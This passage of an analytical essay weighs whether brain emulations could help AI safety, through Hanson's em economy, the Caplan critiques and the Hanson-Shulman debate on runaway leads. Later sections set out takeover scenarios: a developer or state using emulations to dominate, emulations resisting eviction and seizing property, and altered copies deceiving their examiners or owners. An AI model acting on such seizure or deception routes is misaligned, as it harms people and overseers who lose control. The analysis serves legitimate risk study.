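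The same money might also bring AI forward by 0.8 days, and that harm could outweigh the benefit. If an extra year of preparation for AGI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise that risk by about 21 in a million, seven times the benefit. The harm and benefit would be equal if a year of preparation reduced the risk by only 0.14 percentage points. Every input is a guess, and the memo's author thinks the most likely effect on AI's arrival is zero. Still, anyone who dismisses the harm because 0.8 days is so little time has the same reason to dismiss the benefit, which is also very small.

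The 1% could be too low if governments took a halt seriously, and in 2026 the idea gained influential support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, according to the news agency ANI. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards. It also reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. A pause that one company can end whenever it chooses is very different from a halt that binds every developer for a year. Slower progress could help emulation a little by giving neuroscience more time, but governments would probably need to agree on a halt and enforce it for emulations to arrive before superintelligence.

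### Whether an emulated person would stay trustworthy

All the safety uses assume that an emulation keeps the character of the person it copies. People decide which colleagues to trust by how those colleagues behave in ordinary life. An emulation would wake up without its body, possibly as one of hundreds of copies, with an owner who could pause or delete it. Even a perfect copy of a reliable person might behave differently in that position.

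The owner could limit changes in an emulation by restarting it from a saved state each morning. Salamon mentions saving a copy at a moment of peak productivity, and jokes that Big Brother could use the same method to keep someone's goals fixed. Daily restarts would prevent gradual drift, but they would also prevent the emulation from learning from long projects. They would give the owner great power over the emulation, so the public would have to trust the owner as well as the person copied.

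An emulation running at five times human speed would live through five years for every year its supervisors did, which would leave them less time to notice problems. Its opinions could change for ordinary human reasons, such as isolation or resentment, or because its learning rules were slightly wrong.

Deliberate changes to emulations carry the greatest risk. Engineers would want to make emulations more intelligent to keep up with AI, and could do so by trial and error, keeping whichever changes improved test scores. But Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Drugs and small genetic differences already affect personality and thinking, and a large increase in intelligence would be a much bigger intervention. Engineers who selected for intelligence alone could end up with a copy that had lost its concern for other people.

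Eth replies that emulations would be careful about modifying themselves because they would not want to become people they disapproved of. An unaltered copy of the same person could also question the altered one and refuse to approve the change. This might catch obvious damage, but it would be less reliable after many small changes, each of which seemed acceptable to the copy before it, or once the altered copy was clever enough to deceive its examiner.

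It is unclear whether an altered emulation would still be easier to trust than an AI. Engineers could record every neuron in an emulation, but they would have to interpret a brain that evolved. AI developers can choose a model's structure and training, test it on a vast scale, and start again without killing anyone. But people have thousands of years of experience judging one another, and an unmodified emulation would come with a known history. That advantage is strongest for a faithful copy working at human speed for a short time, and it shrinks as owners make the copy faster, smarter or cheaper to run.

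Emulations also have a moral claim that their owners might prefer to ignore. Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, argued at the Oxfordshire workshop that emulations are an easy case for moral concern because they are so similar to humans. If he is right, repeatedly testing and resetting emulations to make them safer would also mistreat them, giving them good reasons to deceive their owners.

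Eth expects emulations to be more ethical than average, but this depends on who chooses them. A public debate about the first few candidates might favour honest and generous people. He concedes that once emulations became cheap enough to hire, employers would select copies for profit, and this pressure would probably be much stronger than the influence of public debate.

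## Hanson's economic model of many emulations

Hanson asks what would happen if employers could copy a worker as easily as a piece of software. He gave a first answer in *If Uploads Come First*, later put part of it into equations, and described a whole society in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects trillions of emulations, or "ems", to compete for work at wages close to the cost of running them. He also expects the economy to grow very fast, with no single person or group controlling it.

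The book assumes that ems are cheap and then applies standard findings from economics and other fields. Hanson expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and to at least 10% after allowing for the chance that they fail. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes these estimates in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*.

### The assumptions

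The model depends on five assumptions:

- **Ems are affordable.** Running one costs less than its work is worth. On today's hardware an em would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, so the model describes a later period.
- **Ems are opaque.** Engineers can copy a brain and make small tweaks, but they don't understand it well enough to redesign it.
- **Ems are easy to copy.** A copy has all the original's skills and can start work immediately.
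- **Markets are competitive and lightly regulated.** People can borrow money to make copies, and nobody limits the number.
- **Other AI is far behind.** When ems arrive, AI built from scratch is less than halfway to human ability, so employers still badly need human skills.

### Why wages fall

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. Suppose she can earn $50 an hour and her hardware rents for $20. A copy would have $30 an hour left over, so a lender could pay to create it and collect the debt from its earnings. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. If the lawyer was willing to work for her running costs alone, people would keep making copies until the wage fell to $20.

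Hanson's growth model, described below, gives an idea of how many copies this would take. In that model, wages fall in proportion to the amount of labour raised to the power 0.75, if nothing else changes. To cut the wage from $50 to $20, labour must therefore increase by a factor of:

(50 ÷ 20)^(1/0.75) ≈ 3.4

Investment in factories and equipment would push wages up again, but higher wages would make further copies profitable. In the long run, the cost of hardware would determine the wage.

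Most people would refuse to live like this, but their refusal would make little difference. Copies of one capable lawyer who accepted the terms could supply the whole market, and the other lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers grew. Wages would stay higher only if the willing lawyers were few enough to agree on a limit, or if governments enforced one. Hanson thinks a limit would require strong worldwide coordination and surveillance.

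Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for skilled people who value life even when it is hard. But Hanson does not expect ems to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money, while those who invested well could afford more copies. Over time, selection would favour whatever habits gave the best long-term financial return.

The book's forecast is less precise than the $20 example. Once companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. With hardware at $20, a wage could be as high as $80, so the lawyer's original $50 already fits the forecast. The fall in hardware prices matters more, because wages would follow it. If hardware halved in price every two years, $20 would become $2.50 after six years, which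 is too little for a living lawyer to survive on.

Ems could survive on this income without hunger, illness or dirt, because virtual comforts cost very little, but they might work 12 hours of each day they experienced. Hanson expects most work to be done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and ends or retires at the end. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the spurs would lose the chance to learn from their work.

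### Growth

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adapts a standard model of economic growth. Output Y depends on the general level of technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M, and all other capital K:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. While humans do all the work that requires intelligence:

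growth = (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year

Once machines can do this work too, businesses can buy labour in the same way as other computers. Labour's 0.25 then joins the 0.02 for computers, and the slow growth of the human population no longer matters:

growth = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year

The economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

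Nearly all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, growth under the second formula would be 1% ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3% a year, no faster than before. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25% a year. Some demand for human workers would also slow growth. If people insisted that humans do a fifth of the work, measured by labour's share in the model, the economy would take 27 months to double.

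The economy grows much faster in other versions of the model. When Hanson lets technology improve with experience, reducing the human contribution from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates without limit. Because such small changes alter the result so much, the model can be used to show that very fast growth is possible, but not to predict how fast it would be.

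*The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of one month for the economy, based on two rough estimates. Factories today take about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain, so an economy whose factories could also make workers might double about that quickly. Hanson also looks at how much growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming. A similar jump would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

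Hanson expects the age of ems to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. Two years of monthly doubling would make the economy 17 million times larger. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he is less specific about the cause and speed. He predicts that sometime in the next few centuries the economy will probably begin to double every few months or faster.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, rejected the monthly doubling figure in a review for Econlib. He argued that planning rules could delay construction, natural resources could run short, and slow human workers would have to do any essential task that ems were bad at. In a further exchange on Econlib (2016), he put the chance of monthly doubling at no more than one in a million, even if ems existed. Hanson replied that people could have made the same objections before farming or industry,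 and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

Two past jumps are very little evidence, and neither shows that mines and power stations could double in a month. Caplan's estimate of one in a million also seems far too confident, since he offers no model of how the obstacles would limit growth. The case for faster growth is much stronger than for any particular speed.

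### Speed and cities

Hanson expects the typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed. He assumes running costs rise in proportion to speed, so an em whose hardware rents for $20 an hour at human speed would cost $20,000 an hour at 1,000 times that speed. But it would do 1,000 hours of work in that time, so each hour of work would still cost $20. Managers and programmers would run faster than most other workers because they could then coordinate more tasks.

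Fast ems would need to live close together. Light takes 100 microseconds to travel 15 kilometres and back, which an em at 1,000 times human speed would experience as a tenth of a second, short enough for a comfortable conversation. To that em, a one-hour flight would feel like six weeks. Hanson therefore expects most ems to live in a few huge, dense cities, or perhaps only one, with cooling pipes filling about half the space. Traffic would not limit a city's size, because ems could meet without moving their hardware.

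Caplan doubts this, because working from home has not made cities much larger and virtual workers would have fewer reasons to live near one another. Much depends on how fast ems run. At human speed, an em could talk to another up to 15,000 kilometres away with the same tenth-of-a-second delay. The first ems would probably run at close to human speed, so they would have little reason to crowd into one city or live under one government.

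### Lost wages and rising investments

Ordinary people would lose their jobs but could still own shares, land and patents. In his essay, Hanson argues that total wealth would rise enough to make nearly everyone better off if people owned a suitable mix of investments. If the economy doubled every month, a $10,000 investment that kept pace with it would be worth about $41 million after a year.

Someone with no investments would get nothing from this. Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, in which Caplan examines five randomly chosen pages of the book, quotes Hanson's warning that people who have no assets and get no help from charity or government are likely to starve. Hanson suggests that people could sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares before ems arrive. He also thinks governments should tax ems and copying to compensate the losers, instead of banning the technology. Whether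 most people gained would therefore depend on politics as well as growth.

Even after a successful transition, humans might not stay in control for long. Hanson expects human wealth to grow rapidly but eventually become a small fraction of the total, because humans would invest less skilfully than ems and spend more of their income.

### Why Hanson expects many centres of power

Hanson expects dispersed control mainly because large organisations struggle to do many different things well. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he discusses a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods. Most product categories had a few dominant brands, but no brand had more than 75% of its category. Since there are many categories, a company can dominate one without dominating the economy. He expects that a few clans, or groups of copies descended from one person, will similarly lead each occupation.

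Specialists gain by trading with one another. In Hanson's growth model, every job makes the others more valuable, so a clan of lawyers benefits when a clan of engineers does its work well. Contracts and reputations would help sustain this trade. For instance, lenders could refuse credit to a whole clan if one member deliberately defaulted.

Hanson also thinks that shared laws would discourage ems from seizing other people's property. He compares such a seizure to short people deciding to kill all the tall people. Even if they could, they would worry about which group would be next, and many have tall friends. He accepts that segregated groups rebel more often, so he advises against banishing ems to separate places or treating them as property.

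These arguments make dispersed control plausible, but the wage model does not prove it. The model assumes competitive markets, so it cannot show that markets would stay competitive. Hanson says that companies might merge into a few giants if some new method let them manage many different products.

Ems might provide such a method. An executive running faster than everyone else could supervise more people and fill important posts with copies of himself. *The Age of Em* predicts larger and better-managed firms, and says that strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are today. Power would stay dispersed only if the costs of running a very large organisation outweighed these advantages.

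### Few originals and few rulers

Although Hanson expects many competitors, he also expects his world to be very unequal:

| Measure | What Hanson expects |
|---|---|
| People whose copies do most of the work | A few dozen (1994), a few hundred (blog) or about 1,000 (book) |
| Cities where most ems live | A handful, perhaps one |
| Nations where most ems live | A handful |
| Firms | Larger than today's, with higher market shares |
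| Largest share held by any one person, clan, firm, city or nation | Probably no more than a third |

The figure of a few dozen applies if scanning is very expensive or hardware is already cheap when ems arrive. The first people scanned could then gain so much experience that nobody scanned later could catch up. Hanson therefore argues that delaying ems would increase inequality, because hardware would be cheaper by the time they arrived.

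Power could be widely held even if all ems were copies of a few people. If a trillion ems came from 1,000 people, the average clan of copies would have a billion members, who might work for thousands of rival firms or all belong to one company.

Clans could still become powerful. Hanson expects members to trust one another more than identical twins do, and to borrow money, negotiate wages and take part in politics together. If copies of one person really did act together in this way, the em world would have about 1,000 major interest groups instead of a trillion independent voters. Coalitions of clans might then dominate cities and companies.

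Hanson does not derive the limit of one third from his model. The limit would also allow three governments or companies to divide everything between them. He calls this sort of world consistent with "robust competition", but three rivals might find it fairly easy to cooperate against everyone else.

### Would employers choose docile ems?

Hanson assumes that ems would marry, make friends and take part in politics because they are copies of people who do. Caplan objects that employers would choose whom to copy, and would prefer humble workaholics with little private life who would serve without complaint. He argues that such ems would not form clans or own anything, so their human owners would keep all the wealth and power.

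Caplan expects these ems to be slaves. In a later Econlib post (2016), he argues that copying would solve a problem that limited harsh punishment in the past. A slave owner who doesn't know how much each slave can produce may punish many who are already doing their best. An em's owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them, measure what they achieved, and then demand the same from every other copy.

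In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replies that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive. He says research on motivation found that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical work. Caplan answers that the workers in these studies were free to leave. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly under threat of death. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) separately says that some statements in Hanson's review of the history of slavery are wrong and others are open to dispute.

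The Soviet example is weaker than Caplan suggests, because nobody knows whether the scientists would have worked even better with good pay and no threats. But Hanson's claim in the book that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves is true only once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware. Before then, the owner of an em that earned $50 an hour on hardware costing $20 an hour could keep $30 an hour. Slavery would therefore be most tempting at the beginning, when the laws protecting ems might not yet exist.

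Hanson has a better argument about the first ems. Scanning would destroy the original person's brain, so companies would need either volunteers who expected decent treatment or victims they were willing to kill. Volunteers could insist on legal rights for their copies, but they would have to rely on others to enforce those rights.

Caplan judged that 80% of the claims on his five random pages were wrong. Hanson counted 63% from the same comments and blamed half of those on Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. They agreed on some important points, including that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. If Caplan is right that ems would be docile, power would lie with their owners instead of with clans. It could be dispersed if many people owned ems, or concentrated if a few companies did.

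### What would happen to biological humans?

Caplan also complains in Econlib (2016) that only about 2% of the book, by his estimate, covers biological humans, who would suddenly become rich and have nothing they needed to do. Hanson replies that little would happen to them during an era lasting only a year or two.

Caplan compares humans in this world to shareholders, who control a company without doing its work. Hanson doubts that human owners would have so much control, and questions how much power shareholders have over large public companies. The speed of ems would make control far harder. If human owners met once a month, ems running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 83 years between meetings.

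That speed also makes expropriation more likely in any given year. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, and calculates a risk of about 40% per human year. His figure requires about 100 generations in a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be only 40:

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%

An 18% risk each year would still be alarming. The risk could be lower if one peaceful generation made the next more likely to respect the law, or higher if ems gradually came to see humans as outsiders. Hanson calls human survival "a reasonable hope" and offers few guarantees. After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30%.

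Caplan's two criticisms imply different futures. If ems were docile, humans could stay in charge and would have little to fear. If ems were as human as Hanson expects, Caplan thinks they would probably do terrible things to biological humans.

### Would ems stay human?

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's reasoning about an early em economy but doubts that the workers would remain recognisably human. Employers could use the software equivalent of stimulants to keep ems focused all day. They could also control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure to make an em want only to finish its task. Competition might eventually produce what he calls an "Ascended Economy", in which machines trade with one another and no longer serve any human purpose.

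In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that many human habits help people work. Breaks restore concentration, and a wandering mind can notice hidden problems. Love and friendship help people build useful relationships. He expects employers to adjust these features carefully instead of removing them.

This is a good reason to think crude changes would fail, but it doesn't rule out better ones. Alexander points out that researchers could test changes on thousands of identical copies and restore any that they damaged. Fast em scientists could also fit centuries of brain research into one calendar year, so the assumption that ems are opaque might fail during the era the book describes. Hanson says he is predicting the early em era and offers no long-term assurances.

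Major changes to ems could also shift power. An em that cared only about its assigned task would have no loyalty to its clan and no interest in politics. Whoever chose its task would have the power that Hanson expects clans to hold.

### What if AI is cheaper?

AI that was cheaper than ems would undermine the model more directly, because customers who cared only about the work would stop hiring them. Hanson agreed in 1994 that the era of ems would end once human-level AI became available at a competitive price. His forecast therefore depends on such AI arriving much later than ems.

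In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson explained why he expected human-level AI to take a long time. He had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had moved towards human ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, going the whole way would take 200 to 400 years.

Alexander objected that Hanson relied on informal conversations and dismissed large surveys in which researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years. Hanson had not asked neuroscientists for a similar estimate of progress towards emulation. Alexander also argued that engineers usually find their own solutions before they can copy biology. For example, they built cars without imitating muscles and aircraft without flapping wings.

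Events since 2016 have supported Alexander's view. Metaculus users now expect general AI around 2030, decades before most forecasts of human emulation. Hanson's interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, covered the possibility of full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years. Even that timeline would leave ems little time to dominate the economy first, unless emulation arrived much sooner than most forecasters expect.

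Some of Hanson's economics would still apply without ems. His growth equations apply to any machine that can replace human workers, so AI could also drive down wages and enrich the owners of capital. But there would be no clans with human loyalties, and no ems negotiating loans or voting. The owners of AI systems would keep what those systems earned. How widely power was spread would then depend partly on how many companies could offer similar AI at similar prices.

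## Whether the first developer could take control

Hanson's economic model begins once many firms can make emulations. Before then, one team will have the only working emulation, and that team might use its lead to stop a competitive market from forming. In late 2008, Hanson debated a closely related danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that a self-improving AI might suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, or "go foom". Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts about emulations. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

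### Hanson's case that rivals would keep up

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson argues that an emulation that costs more than any human worker has little commercial value, but the sole right to make a cheaper one would be worth trillions of dollars. A 1% chance of winning $1 trillion is worth $10 billion, and Hanson expects dozens of groups to try once such a chance costs less than $1 billion. Most would run out of money within a decade, and others would learn from their failures. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

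News of the first developer's progress would attract enormous investment in its rivals. Hanson cannot imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubts that rivals would have to start again with new methods. He expects the leader to be no more than about a year ahead.

The leading developer would then need to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson thinks engineers could quickly cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, after which savings would get much harder to find. Most would come from thousands of small improvements, so the first team to emulate a person might not be the first to do it cheaply. Customers and regulators could take months or years to accept the product. The winners might become extremely rich, and one country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson doesn't see how either could go on to rule the world.

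His example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his engineers to use their tools to build better tools. He understood the future of computing earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. This is good evidence that a brilliant idea needs many small improvements from other people. It is weaker evidence about emulations, because Engelbart's tools could help his engineers but not replace them.

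### Shulman's case for a runaway lead

Shulman's reply, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", begins at the moment when running an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a living one. The project can then copy its own engineers, who already know the secret design. From that point its progress depends on how many chips it has, because it no longer needs to recruit experts. Shulman describes the process with three quantities, which amount to this equation:

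ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years spent on improving the design, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers. If e rises in proportion to s, research grows at a steady percentage rate. That rate falls over time if e rises more slowly than s, and increases if e rises faster.

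Shulman argues that a few thousand people would still have been making good progress when the cost of running an emulation fell below their wages, so millions of copies of the best of them should make far more progress. He thinks a government could run the copies on hardware from its country's data centres. A private team could sell music, books and games online without revealing who made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled large numbers of computers.

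Hanson objected that this ignores opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $200. Each hour the leader keeps for its own research costs it $200 in lost sales, which is what a rival would pay to hire the same engineer. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail. Hanson replied that if this were such an advantage, firms would merge so they could buy from themselves, but conglomerates usually do worse than smaller firms.

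Hanson's argument works only if the leader sells. Shulman expects the leader to wait, because selling would risk theft and turn a monopoly into a competitive market. If it waited, rivals could not hire the copied engineers at any price. They could still hire living engineers, and Miller points out that investors would lend to a rival with good prospects. The leader's advantage would be small until its copies outnumbered the people its rivals could recruit.

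The equation also doesn't specify how quickly e rises, and Shulman acknowledges that steady doubling would require a very specific relationship. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) similarly argues that predictions of runaway AI rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

### Which technology comes last

If computing is the last technology to mature, the first emulation will use nearly all the hardware its owners can afford, and they will have to buy more for each copy. This is close to Hanson's scenario, in which the first emulations are too expensive to be useful. In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller imagines a similar case, with a group spending $300 million to rent $3 billion worth of hardware for 1,000 hours, just to prove that emulation works. At today's price of about $2 per chip-hour, the same budget would rent 150,000 chips for that long, enough for seven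 emulations at 20,000 chips each.

Miller does not find this slow start reassuring. Everyone would expect prices to fall, so governments might spend trillions trying to win. The United States and China could each prefer that both proceed carefully, yet each could gain by taking risks whatever the other did.

If scanning is the last required technology to be ready, well-tested models and cheap chips may already exist when the first human is scanned. The scan's owner could then immediately run many copies of that person. Hanson expects the first few people scanned to gain a lasting advantage in this case, although their copies might work for competing firms. Rivals would have some warning, because a human scan requires a huge industrial effort.

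The transition would be most abrupt if translation were the last step to be solved. A laboratory that discovered the missing rules for turning scans into emulations could apply them to existing scans on existing chips, without building anything large. Hanson accepts that a burst of insight would make a sudden and unexpected transition more likely.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the same problem for AI. Some researchers had predicted human-level AI by about 2060 because they expected cheap hardware to lead quickly to the right software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argues that if they are right, the first human-level AI would barely fit on the largest computers, so the number of copies could grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. But if good ideas are the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving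 while researchers search for them. The breakthrough would then come with what he calls a "hardware overhang", enough spare computing power to run many copies at once, so a late arrival is likely to be sudden.

Sandberg suggested that speeding up emulation might avoid this, since people could accelerate scanning with money and effort. But he saw that the plan could fail, because emulation would also have an overhang if neuroscience turned out to be the last obstacle.

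That now looks quite likely, because recent estimates of the computing power required are much lower than those in Sandberg's 2014 model. Suppose the first human emulation arrives in 2048, around Schons's optimistic date, and memory prices fall tenfold every 9.6 years, half as fast as Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008. An emulation that would cost $40,000 an hour today would then cost:

$40,000 ÷ 10^(22/9.6) ≈ $200 an hour

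This is about the price of a senior professional, so Shulman's feedback could begin almost as soon as the first emulation ran.

### A six-month lead

An example shows how much a lead might be worth. The leading team has 1,000 living researchers and 100,000 H100 chips. Its rival has the same number of researchers and ten times as many chips, but is six months behind. An emulation working around the clock at human speed does as much as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. At 20,000 chips per emulation, the leader therefore gains:

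(100,000 ÷ 20,000) × 4.2 = 21 full-time researchers

| Chips per emulation | Leader's emulations | Full-time researchers they replace | Leader's research in six months, in researcher-years | Time the rival then needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 | 21 | 510 | 2.7 years |
| 2,000 | 50 | 210 | 605 | 4 months |
| 200 | 500 | 2,100 | 1,550 | 1 month |

The living researchers would do 500 researcher-years of work in six months without emulations, so five emulations add only 2%. If each emulation needed a tenth of the computing power, the emulations would add 21%, and another tenfold reduction would triple the team's output. But these reductions would also make the rival's extra chips more useful, so the rival would catch up sooner. A rival with the same number of chips as the leader would stay six months behind.

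These figures assume that the leader's research does not make its emulations more efficient. To include Shulman's feedback, suppose the leader needed 10,000 researcher-years to make its first emulation, and that efficiency rises in proportion to total research. Even in the bottom row, six months of work would improve efficiency by only about 16%. But if a government gave the leader 10 million chips, a quarter of the world stock projected for the end of 2026, it could run 5,000 emulations at 2,000 chips each. These would equal 21,000 full-time researchers and would double the leader's total research in under six months.

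A runaway lead of this kind therefore needs a very large share of the world's chips as well as cheaper emulations. Shulman imagined many millions of copies running at once. At 100 chips each, the number at which an emulation would cost about as much as a professional earns today, the world's entire stock of chips could run only 400,000 copies.

More researchers might also be of limited use without more computing power for experiments. Every attempt to simplify an emulation would need chips for a trial run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a formula that economists use for this sort of bottleneck. If labour L and computing C matter equally, and both start at 1, the speed of research is:

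(½L^(−0.2) + ½C^(−0.2))^(−5)

With C fixed, an unlimited number of researchers would make research 32 times faster, close to the limit of about 30 that Forethought gives. In the government-backed example, a workforce 22 times its original size would make research only 3.7 times faster. Doubling the total would then take about 2.7 years instead of less than six months, which would give rivals plenty of time to catch up. The dispute depends heavily on the exponent, and nobody knows whether −0.2 is right for emulation research.

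### Leaks, scans and chips

Hanson thinks information about how to make emulations would spread quickly. He thinks humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy the improvements in human brains. Farmers and manufacturers could copy one another, so the first to farm or industrialise gained much smaller leads. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep secrets for months or longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping secrets from Nazi Germany. A project that tested its emulated staff for loyalty might leak less than any human organisation.

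Some parts of an emulation would be easier to steal than others. Copying a 2-petabyte wiring map of a human brain over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than 18 days, which a careful owner should notice. The rules for translating a scan into a working model would probably take up far less space, and an employee might even remember the most important ones.

A rival that stole the rules would still need its own scan, which would take months even in an emergency project helped by superintelligent AI, unless it had already scanned a suitable brain. Scanning a brain in secret would be difficult. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that building the microscopes and preparing the tissue for a one-year scan would need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak. But once the scan existed, its owner could run copies in an ordinary data centre without attracting much attention.

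The developer would also depend on other people. In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson lists conditions that stop one competitor from getting too far ahead, including shared technical standards and firms that own parts of one another or need each other's products. Suppliers and investors would then profit from the leader's success and could demand a say in how it used its emulations. Shulman warns that such agreements last only as long as courts can enforce them, and that a team with overwhelming power could ignore its debts.

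Chip owners would have a more immediate hold over the developer, because they could cut off its computing power. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. Emulation research receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year from public agencies, charities and private investors. A small laboratory that made the first emulation would probably have to rent chips from a company thousands of times richer. Google is unusual because it owns vast numbers of chips and also has researchers who map brains and write tracing software.

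### Seizure by a state

Shulman doubts that a private company would keep control for long. He argues that any American or Chinese president who understood what emulations could do would nationalise the company that made them. In his scenario, the government scans experts chosen for their loyalty and tests copies of them exhaustively. It then puts some copies in charge of military robots and surveillance, while other copies work on improving emulation. Nuclear weapons deter foreign attack until the government is strong enough to disarm everyone else.

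Hanson compared this reasoning to that of Dr Strangelove. He pointed out that war has become rarer, and that people who expect a total war can bring one about. He thought countries would adopt emulations for the same reason they adopt other cheap technology. Miller answered that war is rare mainly because it is no longer profitable, and that it could become profitable again. Shulman added that the powerful have less reason to protect people whose labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive.

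Shulman seems overconfident about nationalisation, since governments have so far left the leading AI developers in private hands. His timetable also depends on emulations running thousands or millions of times faster than people, and present hardware might manage five times at best. But a government could take over data centres within its borders without such speeds, and such a takeover is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a large one. Shulman's preferred safeguard is a treaty backed by inspections. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) describes the underlying worry that emulations or AI could design their successors too quickly for humans to supervise.

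### The eviction problem

Whoever owned the chips would still need the emulations to obey. Shulman applies this problem to Hanson's mature economy in his third argument, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a slightly more productive worker can outbid others for the same chips. An investor can pay for one emulation to learn a new skill, then make as many copies as there is demand for.

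Shulman imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice living in one of Google's data centres. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and copies of Bob, who has learned it, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay their rent, so Google plans to switch them off. They have a strong reason to resist, and other emulations who expect the same treatment may help them. In a fight, numbers, ability and access to weapons could matter more than legal ownership.

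He concludes that Hanson's peaceful market is unstable. If emulations resisted eviction, they would probably seize their owners' property. If owners could make whole groups of copies accept death, they could also use obedient emulations to take over the world.

The first half of this argument is persuasive. Hanson expects many copies to accept being switched off at the end of a working day, but each leaves behind an original who shares almost all its memories. Evicting every copy of Alice, including the original, would leave no version of her alive. Shulman also notes that most genocides in the past century targeted unusually prosperous minorities, and biological humans would be such a minority in Hanson's world. That shows wealth offers little protection, though most prosperous minorities have not suffered genocide.

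The second half is less convincing, because someone who accepted their own death might still refuse to kill others. Owners could also make eviction less threatening by storing emulations instead of deleting them. If each ran one hour in every hundred, its average cost would fall from $40,000 an hour to $400, plus storage. But the emulations would have to trust the owner to keep restarting them.

Hanson says his economic conclusions hardly depend on whether emulations are slaves, debtors or free tenants, but their status would matter a great deal to a first developer that relied on only five of them. The developer could cut their power, restore earlier copies or keep them off the internet, but it would find it much harder to tell whether unwilling experts were doing their best work or had hidden a flaw in a design that only they understood. A developer that scanned willing volunteers and kept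 its promises to them would have a practical advantage.

### If AGI arrives first

If AGI arrives before emulation, Shulman's argument will apply first to AI developers, who will already have workers they can copy. One emulation would also use enough chips to run over a thousand copies of a leading AI model. A six-month lead in emulation would therefore give a team almost no advantage in research labour over companies with AGI and far more chips.

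Those companies would also be best placed to make the first emulation, since they could afford the microscopes and use AI to work out the translation rules. An independent laboratory might still make one first, but it would soon lose its lead once a company with AGI decided to compete. Emulation could still affect who held power if governments stopped further AI development and freed up chips, or if the owners of AGI wanted to supervise it with copies of people they trusted. In both cases, the people who already controlled the chips would decide how many emulations to run and whom to copy.

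## Whether copies would act as one agent

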